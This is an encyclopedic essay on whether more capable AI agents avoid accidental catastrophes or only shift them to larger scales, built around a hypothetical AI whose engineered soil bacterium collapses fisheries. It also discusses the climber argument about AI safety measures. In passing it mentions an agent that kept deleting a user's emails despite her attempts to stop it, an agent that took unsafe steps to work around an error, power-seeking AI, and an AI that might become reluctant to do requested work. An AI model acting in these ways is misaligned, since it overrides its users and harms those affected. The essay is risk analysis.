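# Whether more capable agents leave fewer unforeseen consequences or only move them elsewhere

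## What the question asks

In decision theory and artificial intelligence (AI) research, an agent is a person, organisation or machine that chooses its actions by the results it expects from them. More capable agents usually predict those results better. They also do more, including things nobody has done before, so they make new kinds of mistakes as they stop making old ones. Writers disagree about whether such an agent's serious accidents gradually disappear as it improves, or occur elsewhere and on a larger scale. Most of these writers focus on advanced AI, though the question largely applies to people and organisations too.

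Suppose a seed company gives an AI system the job of growing more wheat with less fertiliser. The system designs a soil bacterium that takes nitrogen from the air and passes it to the roots. It tests the bacterium in greenhouses and then on forty fields, and its yield predictions are right to within a few per cent, so it recommends spreading the bacterium over a whole river basin. In the test fields the bacterium had died off after every harvest, but along the river it picks up a gene from a native species that lets it survive without wheat, and it adds nitrogen to the water all year. Algae bloom, their decay uses up the oxygen in the coastal sea, and fisheries that fed several million people collapse. By then nobody can remove the bacterium. The system's goal was to grow wheat, and it would have recommended something else if it had predicted this result.

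The better-known worry is about agents that seek power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, start from the premise that self-preservation and resources help with a wide range of final goals, so a capable system may come into conflict with humans over control. The wheat system resisted nobody and took nothing, so preventing power-seeking would not have saved the fisheries.

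The collapse is an accidental catastrophe, meaning one that the agent neither aimed at nor knowingly accepted in pursuing its aim. (Many writers reserve "catastrophe" for something larger. Bales and colleagues use it for globally devastating harm, or for threats to human existence, autonomy or potential.) This definition of "accidental" depends on what the agent knew, and not everyone defines the word that way. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use it for harm that the developers and users did not intend, which includes harm from a system that carries out a badly written objective exactly as written. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is closer to the definition used here. It separates misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intent, from accidents, where people or AI systems do harm without realising the consequences. Google DeepMind's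 safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), likewise treats mistakes separately from misuse and misalignment, but warns that many real scenarios will mix them.

Which arguments are relevant depends on where the line falls. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective tends towards catastrophe, because no objective that people can write down captures all they care about. Under their conditions, simple or even random behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from competence. Such a system might predict the harm exactly and still cause it, because nothing in its objective counts against it. Better prediction would not help and could well make things worse. The wheat system differs because a correct prediction would have stopped it.

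### Two senses of "unpredictable"

Much of the writing on advanced AI uses "unpredictable" to describe what observers cannot foresee. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the usual chess example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A novice watching Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster would guess the same next move for either player, because he can only choose the best move he himself can see. He can still be fairly confident that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive.

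*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes how an observer can become less sure of an agent's exact actions while becoming surer of their outcome. It compares Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, with RandomBlue, an imaginary program that draws each move at random from the probabilities the observer would have given to Deep Blue's moves. The observer finds the two programs' moves equally hard to predict. But the observer would take a strange move from Deep Blue as a sign that it has found something good, and one from RandomBlue as a sign that it will lose sooner.

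Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a short proof that people can never fully predict a superintelligent system. Anyone who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter than any person. Even if the proof holds, it leaves open how well the system predicts the effects of its own actions. Being hard to predict is also not a reliable sign of skill. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a program less competent than a human can baffle humans by searching among options they seldom consider.

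The wheat case involves the other sense, in which an agent cannot predict the results of its own moves. Neither sense implies the other. A bulldozer driver who follows a marked route is predictable, but he may still cut through an unmapped gas main. Deep Blue's programmers could not have named its next move, but it calculated where that move led better than they could.

In Yudkowsky's airport example, the passenger has to believe that his friend wants to get him to the airport, plans well enough to do it, and knows the city. Yudkowsky describes this knowledge as a relation between the friend and the city. If the main bridge fell down overnight and the friend has not heard, the passenger's confidence is misplaced, however well the friend plans. The need for such knowledge is easy to overlook in chess, because the rules are fixed and the program has them all. The inference from "it is smarter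 than its opponents" to "it will get what it aims at" is therefore very strong in chess, but elsewhere it is only as strong as the agent's knowledge of its environment.

An unforeseen consequence is an effect that the acting agent itself did not predict, whether or not it surprised an onlooker. An onlooker's surprise proves little because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, an unexpected strategy can have a perfectly acceptable outcome. Of two small real incidents, only the second seems to fit the definition. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* describes a director of alignment at Meta who connected an agent to her email and watched it delete messages despite her attempts to stop it. The deletions alarmed her, but the agent presumably predicted that deleting messages would remove them. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), a study of the harm agents do while trying to recover from harmless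 errors, reports an agent that met a 404 error (a web server's reply when it cannot find a page) and took a series of unsafe steps to get around it. The episode ended with a block on the associated OpenAI account and a report to the billing contact. The agent probably had not predicted that, so this incident is closer to the wheat case, though on a far smaller scale.

### Where surprises come from

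Some surprises are chance events that the agent's model already allows for. If the wheat system gives a drought in the first season a probability of one in ten and the drought comes, its model was still sound. No amount of intelligence can prevent the drought, though a good predictor can weigh the risk properly. If the system had put the chance of a fisheries collapse at one in fifty and recommended the release anyway, the collapse would not meet the definition of an accidental catastrophe, because the system would have knowingly accepted the risk.

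Model error is a difference between the agent's model of the world and how the world works. Perhaps the system did model gene exchange between soil bacteria but set the rate a hundred times too low. It might then have put the chance of a collapse at one in a billion when the true figure was nearer one in a hundred. Data can correct such an error, but only if someone collects the data in conditions where the error shows.

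The agent may instead never have conceived of the possibility. Its model may have contained nothing about life outside wheat fields, so it never considered what the bacterium would do in a river. Strictly speaking, this is an extreme form of model error, in which a real possibility gets no probability because the model omits it. It needs separate treatment because the agent's own error estimates give no warning of it. An agent can estimate the error in its gene-exchange rate, but not in a quantity it has not thought of. Setting aside some probability for "something else" may make the agent more cautious, but it gives the agent no specific reason to sample the river.

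Games make this last source look rarer than it is. Arbital points out that if Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, an observer who gives each a 5% probability is certain to be well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. This works because the list of moves is complete, but nobody has a complete list of the effects of releasing an organism. Even in a game, the list is complete only while the program makes only legal moves. Arbital imagines a tic-tac-toe program that turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face.

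### Reach, foresight and the tested regime

Reach is the range and scale of the effects an agent's actions can have. Foresight is how accurately an agent predicts the effects of the actions it is considering. Foresight therefore depends on the actions as well as the agent. The wheat system, using the same model, has good foresight about a forty-first field and poor foresight about a river basin. An agent whose reach is growing can therefore predict worse on average than it did last year without having lost any skill, because it is now considering actions whose effects are harder to predict.

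The tested regime is the set of conditions under which someone has checked the agent's model of the world against outcomes. For the wheat system, that means some greenhouses and forty fields. A model that captures the right causes can hold far beyond the cases it was tested on, so an agent acting outside the tested regime does not necessarily mean it will go wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that when a deployed AI system meets conditions that differ from training, the difference does not by itself establish failure, and its importance depends on what has changed.

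They also describe several ways in which old evidence can stop applying without any obvious sign. Inputs may look familiar while the relationship between inputs and results has changed. Average performance may hold steady while rare and costly cases get worse. An agent's own actions can also lead it into situations it has never met, even if the underlying rules stay the same. This last problem affected the wheat system, whose recommendation put the bacterium in a new place, the river, though the biology was the same as in the forty fields.

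### A simple accounting

A crude formula for the expected harm from unforeseen effects, H, brings these quantities together:

H = N × q × p × D

N is the number of actions the agent attempts, and q is the share of them that fall outside the tested regime. p is the chance that such an action has a serious unforeseen effect, and D is the average damage when it does. Growing reach mostly raises N, q and D, while better foresight lowers p. The numbers below are invented for two agents, the second of which predicts ten times more accurately than the first.

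| | First agent | Second agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, actions attempted | 1,000 | 5,000 | × 5 |
| q, share outside the tested regime | 0.1 | 0.2 | × 2 |
| p, chance of a serious unforeseen effect | 0.01 | 0.001 | ÷ 10 |
| D, damage each time | 1 | 20 | × 20 |
| H, expected harm | 1 | 20 | × 20 |

The first agent takes 100 untested actions and can expect one of them to go badly wrong. The second takes 1,000, each with a tenth of the risk, and can also expect one to go badly wrong. The second agent's accident would be twenty times as bad, so its expected harm is twenty times as high. Yet anyone tracking the rate of serious accidents across all the actions each agent attempts would report steady progress, because that rate falls from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000.

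The product N × q × D rose 200-fold, from 100 to 20,000, so the second agent does less expected harm than the first only if p falls more than 200-fold, to below one in 20,000. The tenfold gain only reduced p to one in 1,000.

Averages are also inadequate if a single accident could be final, because the chance of at least one then matters most. For independent actions, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^(N × q), which is about 63% for both agents. At the break-even value of p, the second agent would still have about a 5% chance of causing at least one accident of the larger kind.

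The formula ignores accidents inside the tested regime, which checking should make rarer but does not rule out. It also treats the four quantities as independent, though they can change together. When the agent observes the results of an untested action, it adds to what it has tested, which can lower q. More importantly, an agent that can tell which of its untested actions are dangerous can drop them, lowering both p and D.

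The dispute is about whether p falls faster than N × q × D grows. The frontier of foresight is the boundary between actions whose important effects the agent can predict and those whose effects it cannot. According to the relocation view, greater capability moves this frontier outward without making serious unforeseen consequences negligible. The agent uses its better predictions to attempt more, and growth in N, q and D offsets much or all of the fall in p. According to the negligible-accident view, sufficiently good prediction makes accidental catastrophe too unlikely to matter, because p eventually falls too fast for growth in N, q and D to offset.

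The two views partly overlap. The relocation view allows for some decline in H, as long as H stays large enough to worry about, and the negligible-accident view allows H to rise for a while before it falls. One reader took roughly the second position in the discussion under the essay *superintelligent ai will make mistakes*. He thought the first human-level AI systems might be good engineers and bad strategists, and that mistakes would "almost completely disappear" at some level of extreme superintelligence. The essay's author leaned the other way in a reply to a different reader. He wrote that an AI attempting something radically new will have no existing knowledge to help it, and that he feared such a system might kill everyone by accident.

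## The case that more capable agents run into new unforeseen consequences

*superintelligent ai will make mistakes*, which juggins posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2025, argues that an agent that keeps improving will also keep failing because of the way it learns. In his view, an agent gains an ability by acting, and it fails some of the time while it learns. What it has learnt carries over only imperfectly to new tasks, and there is always a harder task than the ones it has mastered. He concludes that even a superintelligent AI will make mistakes, though it may make them at tasks no human could attempt.

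### The incompetence gap

Juggins calls the difference between what an AI attempts and what it can do reliably the "incompetence gap". The wheat system could reliably raise the yield of a field, but it attempted to treat a river basin. More skill does not necessarily narrow the gap. If an AI can reliably run projects costing up to $10 million and people give it projects of up to $12 million, the gap is $2 million. If its successor can reliably run projects of up to $100 million and people give it projects of up to $120 million, the gap is $20 million, although both systems overreach by 20%.

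An agent that knew exactly where its reliability ended could stop there, or at least slow down. Juggins thinks this self-calibration is hardest at the edge of an agent's ability. His account of learning suggests that this is because an agent finds out how often it succeeds at a kind of task by trying it many times, and at the edge it has few tries to go by. Even the wheat system's forty successful fields rule out only failure rates above about 7% (at 95% confidence), and only for similar fields, since data from old conditions cannot by themselves show what will happen in new ones.

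Several readers of the essay disputed how much failure an agent needs. One pointed out that books and schools exist so that people don't have to repeat the failures of others, so an AI that had absorbed all written knowledge might learn new skills with very few failures of its own. Juggins agreed that facts reduce the amount of failure, but replied that people mostly get their facts by trying things and writing down what happened. The reader largely agreed, though he still thought that existing data contain enough undiscovered know-how to work out how to do many things nobody has ever done. Another reader expected a superintelligence to simulate the world from millions of identical parts, which takes far less data than fitting a model whose parts all differ. He acknowledged that this assumes the world has the same structure as the simulation. If either reader is right, an AI's reliable range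 could extend far beyond human experience. The range would still have a limit, but the AI might have no reason to try anything beyond it.

A third reader asked whether errors like the one in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem do anything to stop humans from dominating chimpanzees. Juggins was not claiming that they do. He told the first reader he thinks a fallible superintelligence is more dangerous than an infallible one, because its accidents would add to any harm it did deliberately. He conceded that blunders might save people from a deliberate attack, but not for long, because wiping out humanity would soon stop being difficult for it.

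He also agreed completely with a forecast by the first reader that is close to the relocation view. The first reader expected that people, and later AI systems, would keep finding and fixing failures to make AI more useful, until the only ones left were those that nobody could anticipate or fix. Things would then seem to go well for an unknown length of time.

The essay's conclusion raises the possibility of an AI that does nothing for fear of failing. Juggins explained in the discussion that an AI might learn that it could take actions that would destroy it, in ways people did not understand. It might then become averse to risk and reluctant to do some of what people asked. This would narrow the gap by reducing what the AI attempts.

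Even if there is always a harder task, it doesn't follow that the agent will attempt it, or that failing at it would be catastrophic. Andrew Wiles was working at the edge of human ability when he made an error in his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the error hurt nobody. A chess program that loses to a better one hurts nobody either. The relocation view follows only if the agent keeps attempting things at the edge of its ability that affect many people and that nobody can undo.

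The reasons to expect more capable agents to run into new unforeseen consequences come more from economics than from the nature of learning. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) rejects building only 2010-level AI as a safety proposal, because the benefits of more capable systems are so strong that many developers would build them anyway. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has compared a capable AI to an expert mountain guide, whose skill gets him hired for more dangerous climbs. People similarly give more ambitious work to systems that have earned their trust. This seems likely to continue while accidents are small and rare, but it could weaken after a bad one.

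### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, use a climber to make a related argument. A woman is four feet up a cliff, and an onlooker is certain that she will fall at some point. She asks him for chalk to improve her grip, which would help her get higher but would not prevent the fall. He should refuse, because falling from four feet would break a few bones, while falling from much higher would kill her.

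The three philosophers think that some measures to make AI safer work like the chalk. They call their general version the non-deterministic argument, and it has four premises:

1. Certain failure: a safety failure will occur. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. Getting worse: the more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one expects the world to be.
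3. Comparison: the expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with the safety measure than without it.
4. Common decency: if one expects an action to make things go worse than not acting, one should not do it.

It follows that nobody should provide the safety measure. The argument is "non-deterministic" because its second and third premises are about expectations. The climber might land on a pillow or a spike, as long as higher falls are worse on average. The argument does not apply to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous later. The paper presents the argument as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks absurd, and challenges the reader to choose a premise to give up.

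Suppose, for illustration, that the climber has a 10% chance of falling on each metre and keeps going until she falls. On average, she falls on the tenth metre. If chalk halves the risk, she falls on the twentieth on average. If the damage from a fall grows with the square of the height, expected damage rises about fourfold, even though each metre has become safer.

The argument is about precautions that people take with AI, and the failures it covers include deliberate attacks as well as accidents. But an agent's own foresight can have the same effect as those precautions. The wheat system's good predictions on a small scale led to its bacterium being used on a large one. If the system had predicted less well, the bacterium might have killed the wheat in the greenhouse, and nobody would have allowed it near a river.

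### Does the fall have to come?

In the example above, the climber never stops. Suppose instead that she is content to stay on a ledge at ten metres. The same chalk now cuts her chance of falling from 65% to 40% and the expected damage by nearly 30%. So the conclusion depends on whether the climb has an end. When Cappelen and colleagues posted their abstract on an online forum, one reader asked whether they were just assuming the conclusion. That seems a bit harsh, since they go on to argue for the premise, but their conclusion does depend mostly on failure being certain.

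Two of the three have since worked with probabilities below one. Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list four ways in which humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- humanity bans the research
- the systems' goals do not lead them to destroy humanity
- people reliably detect and disable the systems that would

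If each of these four ways to survive has an even chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the risk of destruction is one in sixteen. The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that there may be other ways to survive, so Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's method can only give an upper bound on the risk. Replying to critics, the three accepted this in principle but doubted that the bound was far too high. A one-in-sixteen risk would be terrible, but the climber argument needs destruction to be certain.

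The authors describe another limit in the climber paper's footnotes. Once the climber is high enough for any fall to kill her, going higher makes the fall no worse. They answer that AI may have no such maximum, because it could do worse things to people than kill them. That answer fits a hostile system better than a careless one. An accident could kill everyone, but it is hard to see how one would keep everyone alive to torture them. So the damage from an accidental catastrophe probably does have a maximum, and beyond that point only the probability of the catastrophe matters.

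### Why precision might lose to power

Cappelen and colleagues defend the premise that failure is certain against people they call optimists. They argue that a longer wait means a more powerful AI and a worse disaster, so an optimist has to claim that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, not just that safety measures will make disasters rarer. They raise three obstacles to this claim, which apply to foresight to different degrees.

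Safety measures depend on fallible parts, such as regulators, programmers and the physical devices that cut the power, and these can realistically be made only so reliable. Using several measures at once can reduce the risk. Three measures that each fail one time in 100, independently, will all fail together only one time in a million. But if a shared cause defeats all three one time in 1,000, adding more measures with the same weakness can't bring the risk below that. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* examines seven general conditions that might defeat many safety techniques together, and treats them as much more worrying than weaknesses specific to one family of techniques.

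Bottlenecking is a weaker argument when applied to foresight, because most of the parts listed are people, and a superhuman predictor need not have human limits. The point about shared causes does apply to foresight. The wheat system could have checked its forecast with ten different models, but if all ten had learnt from the same greenhouses and fields, they could all have missed the river.

**The perfection barrier.** In this argument, achieving very high safety is compared to playing darts. Hitting a bullseye that covers 10% of the board can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. Causing damage doesn't take such precision, because using great power at random will do plenty of it. The bacterium, for example, damaged the fisheries without anyone aiming it at them. This obstacle matters most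 for foresight. In the accounting example, the better predictor still had to cut its risk per untested action from one in 1,000 to below one in 20,000. An agent that relied on trials alone would need about 3,000 without a failure to establish the first figure at 95% confidence and about 60,000 to establish the second, and nobody can run 60,000 releases into river basins.

It is not clear, though, that avoiding catastrophe is much like hitting a bullseye with a dart. The wheat system only had to treat the river as a possible risk and keep the bacterium out of it, without predicting what would happen to the algae, the oxygen or the fish. For many dangerous actions, holding back is easy and takes little precision. Precision matters most when the agent has to act in an unfamiliar situation and get it right the first time. A powerful agent that lacks precision won't necessarily cause damage either,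 since most random changes to a soil bacterium would presumably just make it worse at surviving.

According to the **equilibrium fluctuation** argument, even if AI improves safety as fast, on average, as it becomes more dangerous, the balance will fluctuate, and a brief lapse is enough for a disaster. An analogy is Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman may usually be ahead, but there is a disaster the first time he falls behind, and the later that happens, the worse it is. An agent's foresight could similarly fall behind its reach if it gains a new power before it has a good model of what that power does.

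Whether fluctuations must eventually lead to disaster depends on whether safety gains on danger over time. In the simplest model, safety's lead over danger follows a random walk that starts at m and changes each year by an average of μ, with a standard deviation of σ. The chance that the lead ever disappears is then about e^(−2μm/σ²). If safety only keeps pace on average, so that μ is 0, the chance is 100%, as the authors say. With a starting lead of 1, an average gain of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, it is about 11%.

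### Mitigation, holism and pausing

People might accept that a failure is coming and try to reduce the harm. Cappelen and colleagues call this mitigation and accept that it can work in ordinary cases, such as developing an antiviral for a patient whom an AI is about to infect. They doubt that it can deal with the largest failures. Throwing a rock into a pond easily makes a ripple, but cancelling the ripple takes very finely tuned action, and deaths cannot be reversed at all. They also argue that mitigation could make things worse by spreading out the times at which failure might come. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average.

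They concede that handles fixed to the cliff would make a fall less likely and would also let the climber slow herself if she did fall. She might then climb higher and still expect to be hurt less, so the second premise may fail, and they say that climbing with handles could be a great idea. For an agent acting on the world, the equivalent of a handle would be a way to notice an unexpected effect early and reverse it. The wheat system had no such handle, because nobody could remove the bacterium.

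The authors use the term "holists" for people who look beyond the first failure. Some holists argue that a worse first failure teaches more than a mild one. The authors answer that if chalk makes a single climb go worse, it makes every climb go worse. But this treats the climbs as independent, and learning from one climb changes the odds on the next. The authors admit they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks a bad enough first fall would end all climbing for good. *AI Survival Stories* turns a similar idea into a policy of using AI accidents to win support for a ban on building more powerful systems. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne stress that this means being ready to act on accidents, not causing them.

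A holist might also say that AI's benefits outweigh even a final catastrophe. The authors have no strong view on this but call it a dangerous gamble, because every possible benefit has a possible harm to weigh against it.

The most interesting holist they consider thinks the worst will happen whatever anyone does. Suppose a terrorist is going to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack larger, but it is obviously right. They agree about the village but deny that AI is like this. Nobody can be sure the final disaster will happen, and losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. Fewer early accidents could also attract more investment and make the disaster happen sooner. They accept that the overall balance is complicated.

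Two of the forum responses bear on the third premise, which compares AI's power at its first failure with and without the safety measure. A reader who works on alignment methods (ways of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend) called the paper's point excellent and said that his own methods were vulnerable to it. But he added that people seem to be rushing ahead even though they know of no promising methods. If developers will build equally powerful AI without a safety measure, withholding the measure does not limit how powerful AI is when it first fails. The reader who suspected that the argument assumed its conclusion thought it also overlooked the main measure safety advocates ask for, a pause or halt in development. A pause differs from the climber's chalk because it would stop AI from becoming more powerful.

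## The case that a superhuman predictor would almost never cause a catastrophe by accident

The climber argument assumes that the climber eventually falls. Someone who holds the negligible-accident view can agree that higher falls are worse and still expect a good enough climber to test every hold before trusting it, and so never fall. The case for this view is spread across a book, an encyclopedia and a few forum comments, and it contains four arguments, any of which could be right even if the others are wrong.

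### Does knowing how to build something reveal its dangers?

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction sets off more. Fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei that powers atomic bombs, was not discovered until five years later. Szilard did not know which element would work, but he already saw that a chain reaction might make a bomb.

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be dangerous mainly because of the power it confers, since any deep understanding of nature can do harm as well as good. A forum reader replied that people had been able to predict the harm from very dangerous technologies quite early, citing the chain reaction and mirror life, a kind of organism nobody has made yet. A superintelligence could presumably predict such harm too, so one aligned to a principle like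 "don't develop marginally dangerous technology" should be able to follow it.

A superhuman predictor might avoid accidental catastrophes with the most dangerous technologies because what makes them work also makes them dangerous. Anyone who can work out that a nuclear chain reaction will run can also work out roughly how much energy it will release. Similarly, an agent that designs a bacterium knows that the bacterium reproduces, so it has reason to ask where else the bacterium could live. A single superhuman agent would also have all of its knowledge available at once, while humanity's knowledge is spread across many people. More than a decade after Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

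The argument is weaker when the harm arises through a different mechanism from the benefit. Refrigerator makers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because they were stable and nontoxic, but someone could understand how CFCs cool a refrigerator without knowing that they damage the ozone layer. Nielsen lists them with asbestos, DDT and leaded petrol as inventions whose makers meant to help (*Which Future?*, 2026). In *ASI existential risk*, he also mentions researchers who accidentally engineered a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice.

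Even weapon designers can miss a danger in their own design. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb tested in 1954, knew that they were building a terrible weapon, but they expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The bomb contained two forms of lithium, and they believed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion. But the lithium-7 turned into tritium, a fuel for the explosion, far faster than they expected. As Nielsen recounts, the fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Yet physicists had correctly concluded in 1946 that a thermonuclear explosion would not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere.

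An early warning is also less useful if nobody can tell that it is right. Early in the twentieth century, the scientists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether human emissions would warm the climate. Nielsen says they disagreed because they believed different simple models, and that satisfactory models only began to appear in the 1950s and 1960s. A superhuman predictor would have to pick out the correct prediction without hindsight, though it would presumably be much better at this than people were.

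Nielsen's ranking of threats gives the forum reader some support. He ranks nuclear weapons above CFCs, DDT and climate change, which he places fairly low, as serious but no threat to civilisation. So the worst technology to date is one whose danger people foresaw. But this evidence is limited, because we could not have observed a case in which an unforeseen technology ended civilisation.

This argument gives a reason to expect that p, the chance of a serious unforeseen effect in H = N × q × p × D, is lowest for some of the actions with the largest D. It gives much less reason to expect a low p for harms like the damage to the ozone layer, which have little to do with how the product works.

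### Errors that no human could point out

Arbital, much of which Yudkowsky wrote, offers a more general argument that does not depend on the type of technology. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent epistemically efficient, relative to people, if they cannot predict which way its estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But if people had grounds to believe that its estimate would be 10% too high, it could use the same grounds to lower the estimate. In symbols:

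E[θ − x | h] = 0

Here θ is the true value, x is the agent's estimate, and h is everything people know, including the estimate. The equation means that people expect the agent's error to average zero.

One reader of the article turned the idea into a short proof, which assumes that a superintelligence corrects any bias it knows about and predicts its own remaining errors better than people do. If people could predict one of these errors, the superintelligence could too and would already have corrected it, so it has no errors that people can predict.

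An efficient agent would not have made the wheat system's mistake. A river ecologist would have asked whether the bacterium could survive in the river, so the agent would have asked too. Arbital also defines an instrumentally efficient agent as one whose strategy serves its own preferences at least as well as the best strategy people can think of. If a person could think of an easy way to keep the bacterium out of the water, an instrumentally efficient agent that cared about the fisheries would use it or something better.

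An efficient AI would also take into account the arguments for the relocation view. Juggins predicts that an AI will misjudge its abilities when it attempts something at their edge. If he has good grounds for this, an efficient AI has them too, and it will already have lowered its confidence. The same goes for general lessons from history. If history shows that one new technology in a thousand has a terrible side effect, an efficient AI could not keep putting the risk at one in a million for every new technology, because people could predict that its estimates were too low. It would know roughly how often it was going to be surprised, but not necessarily which action would surprise it. To avoid the surprise, it would have to test or give up a whole class of actions, most of them harmless.

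None of this rules out an error that nobody can predict, because the proof starts from an error that people can predict. Arbital's main comparison is with the stock market, where nobody can reliably predict 10% changes in the share prices of large American companies a month ahead. Arbital accepts that markets can still be wrong and that prices sometimes correct sharply. Efficiency means only that nobody can reliably predict those corrections. Arbital's example of someone who earns steady money by selling options is also relevant to accidents. An experienced investor suspects that such a strategy will occasionally lose everything it has gained, and a long run of small profits does little to remove that suspicion.

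Arbital points out that an efficient agent must learn a model at least as accurate as any that people use. If people sometimes considered the true possibility and the agent didn't, they would predict better than the agent. But the truth can also be something that neither considers. Suppose the native species that gave the wheat system's bacterium its new gene were unknown to science. An agent that had read everything written about rivers might then put the chance of the fisheries collapsing at one in a billion. They would still collapse, and no ecologist could have given a reason to raise the estimate.

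Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* suggests picturing an efficient agent's choices as the output of a time machine that always does whatever leads to its goal, but warns that this picture is a poor guide to how capable the agent is. A real time machine would have no accidents because it would choose by what actually happens, while an efficient agent has to rely on its predictions.

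In the accounting, efficiency keeps p no higher than it would be if the best human experts had reviewed every action and the agent had taken all their good advice. This standard is demanding for a new fertiliser, but much less so for designs that people cannot understand. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares people faced with a superintelligence's solution to someone in the 11th century looking at the blueprint for a modern air conditioner. That person could not find a fault in the wiring, so their lack of objections would be no evidence that it was safe. In the discussion of *superintelligent ai will make mistakes*, juggins likewise doubted that people could recognise a superintelligence's errors.

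A capable agent may not be efficient. Arbital says that corporations are not, though they can do far more than any one person. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or corrects some other mistake that many investors had recognised for years. One commenter objected that debates about AI usually concern systems that are smarter than people in some ways, not in every way. The reply was that efficiency is very plausible given enough raw cognitive power, but that people often assume it when a much weaker assumption would support their conclusion. A comment on Arbital's list of advanced properties argued that many of the safety problems under discussion are hard precisely because the agents are not yet efficient, especially about human behaviour. An AI might design bacteria better than any biologist and still be worse than a local farmer at predicting where people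 will spread them.

### Simulation, staged tests and repair

More capable agents can check more before they act and respond faster afterwards. Their own stake in avoiding disaster gives them a reason to do both.

The reader of *superintelligent ai will make mistakes* who expected mistakes to almost disappear based this on simulation. He thought a superintelligence would first fit a detailed simulation to its data and then fit a simpler model to the simulation. It would model atoms so that it could simulate molecules with less computation, then use molecules to simulate cells, cells to simulate humans, and humans to simulate the world. He made an exception for even smarter superintelligences, because simulating one amounts to building it. He argued that a wise agent would therefore prevent anyone from building one until it had studied the risk. The universe might last a trillion years, so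 he saw almost nothing to gain from building a smarter successor a thousand years sooner.

Simulation can predict side effects that are too complicated for people to work out from known rules, but it can't correct a wrong rule. If the Castle Bravo designers had simulated the bomb a million times, assuming that lithium-7 was inert, they would have got about 6 megatons every time. The agreement between runs would probably have made them more confident. A simulation built up from atoms would need fewer such assumptions, but an agent can only check its rules about atoms under conditions that it or someone else has observed.

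Staged testing does not depend as much on the model being right. Suppose, for illustration, that the wheat system's bacterium has a hidden fault, and that the damage is proportional to the area treated. The system treats a thousandth of the basin, then a hundredth, then a tenth, and then the whole basin. At each of the three trial stages it has an 80% chance of noticing the fault and stopping. Expected damage, as a share of the damage from treating the whole basin at once, is then:

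0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.1 + 0.008 × 1 = 0.015

So testing in stages removes 98.5% of the expected damage. In the earlier accounting example, the more capable agent did 20 times as much expected harm as the less capable one. If the more capable agent alone tested in stages, its expected harm would be 0.3 times that of the less capable agent.

The result changes if some faults do not show in a small trial, perhaps because they need a large population of bacteria or several years to develop. If one fault in ten is like this, expected damage is about 11% of the original figure, and the more capable agent again does over twice as much harm as the less capable one. Nearly nine-tenths of the remaining damage comes from these hidden faults. This fits the relocation view fairly well, even though the testing clearly helped a lot.

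Redundancy and repair mainly reduce D. The wheat system could have given the bacterium two independent genetic switches, either of which would stop it living without wheat. But a single gene from another species might bypass both, which is the problem of shared causes again. Quick repair matters most when damage grows by multiplying. If the bacterium doubles every week, a system that notices it after five weeks has to deal with 32 times the original number, while one that notices after ten has to deal with about 1,000 times. Repair only helps if the agent has a means of repair and survives to use it. No agent would survive false vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of space itself that would destroy everything it reached.

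### Lowering the other risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) comes closest to stating the negligible-accident view outright. He expects a superintelligence to protect humanity from many natural dangers. He also expects it to reduce accidents with new technology, because it would make fewer mistakes than people and judge better when to take precautions.

Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from being in a particular situation, and it grows the longer the situation lasts. For example, if nobody deflects it, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, as the EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* notes. If the chance were a constant one in 1,000 a year, the chance of at least one such impact over a century would be about 10%. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, and it generally doesn't depend on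 how long the move takes. The EA Forum entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

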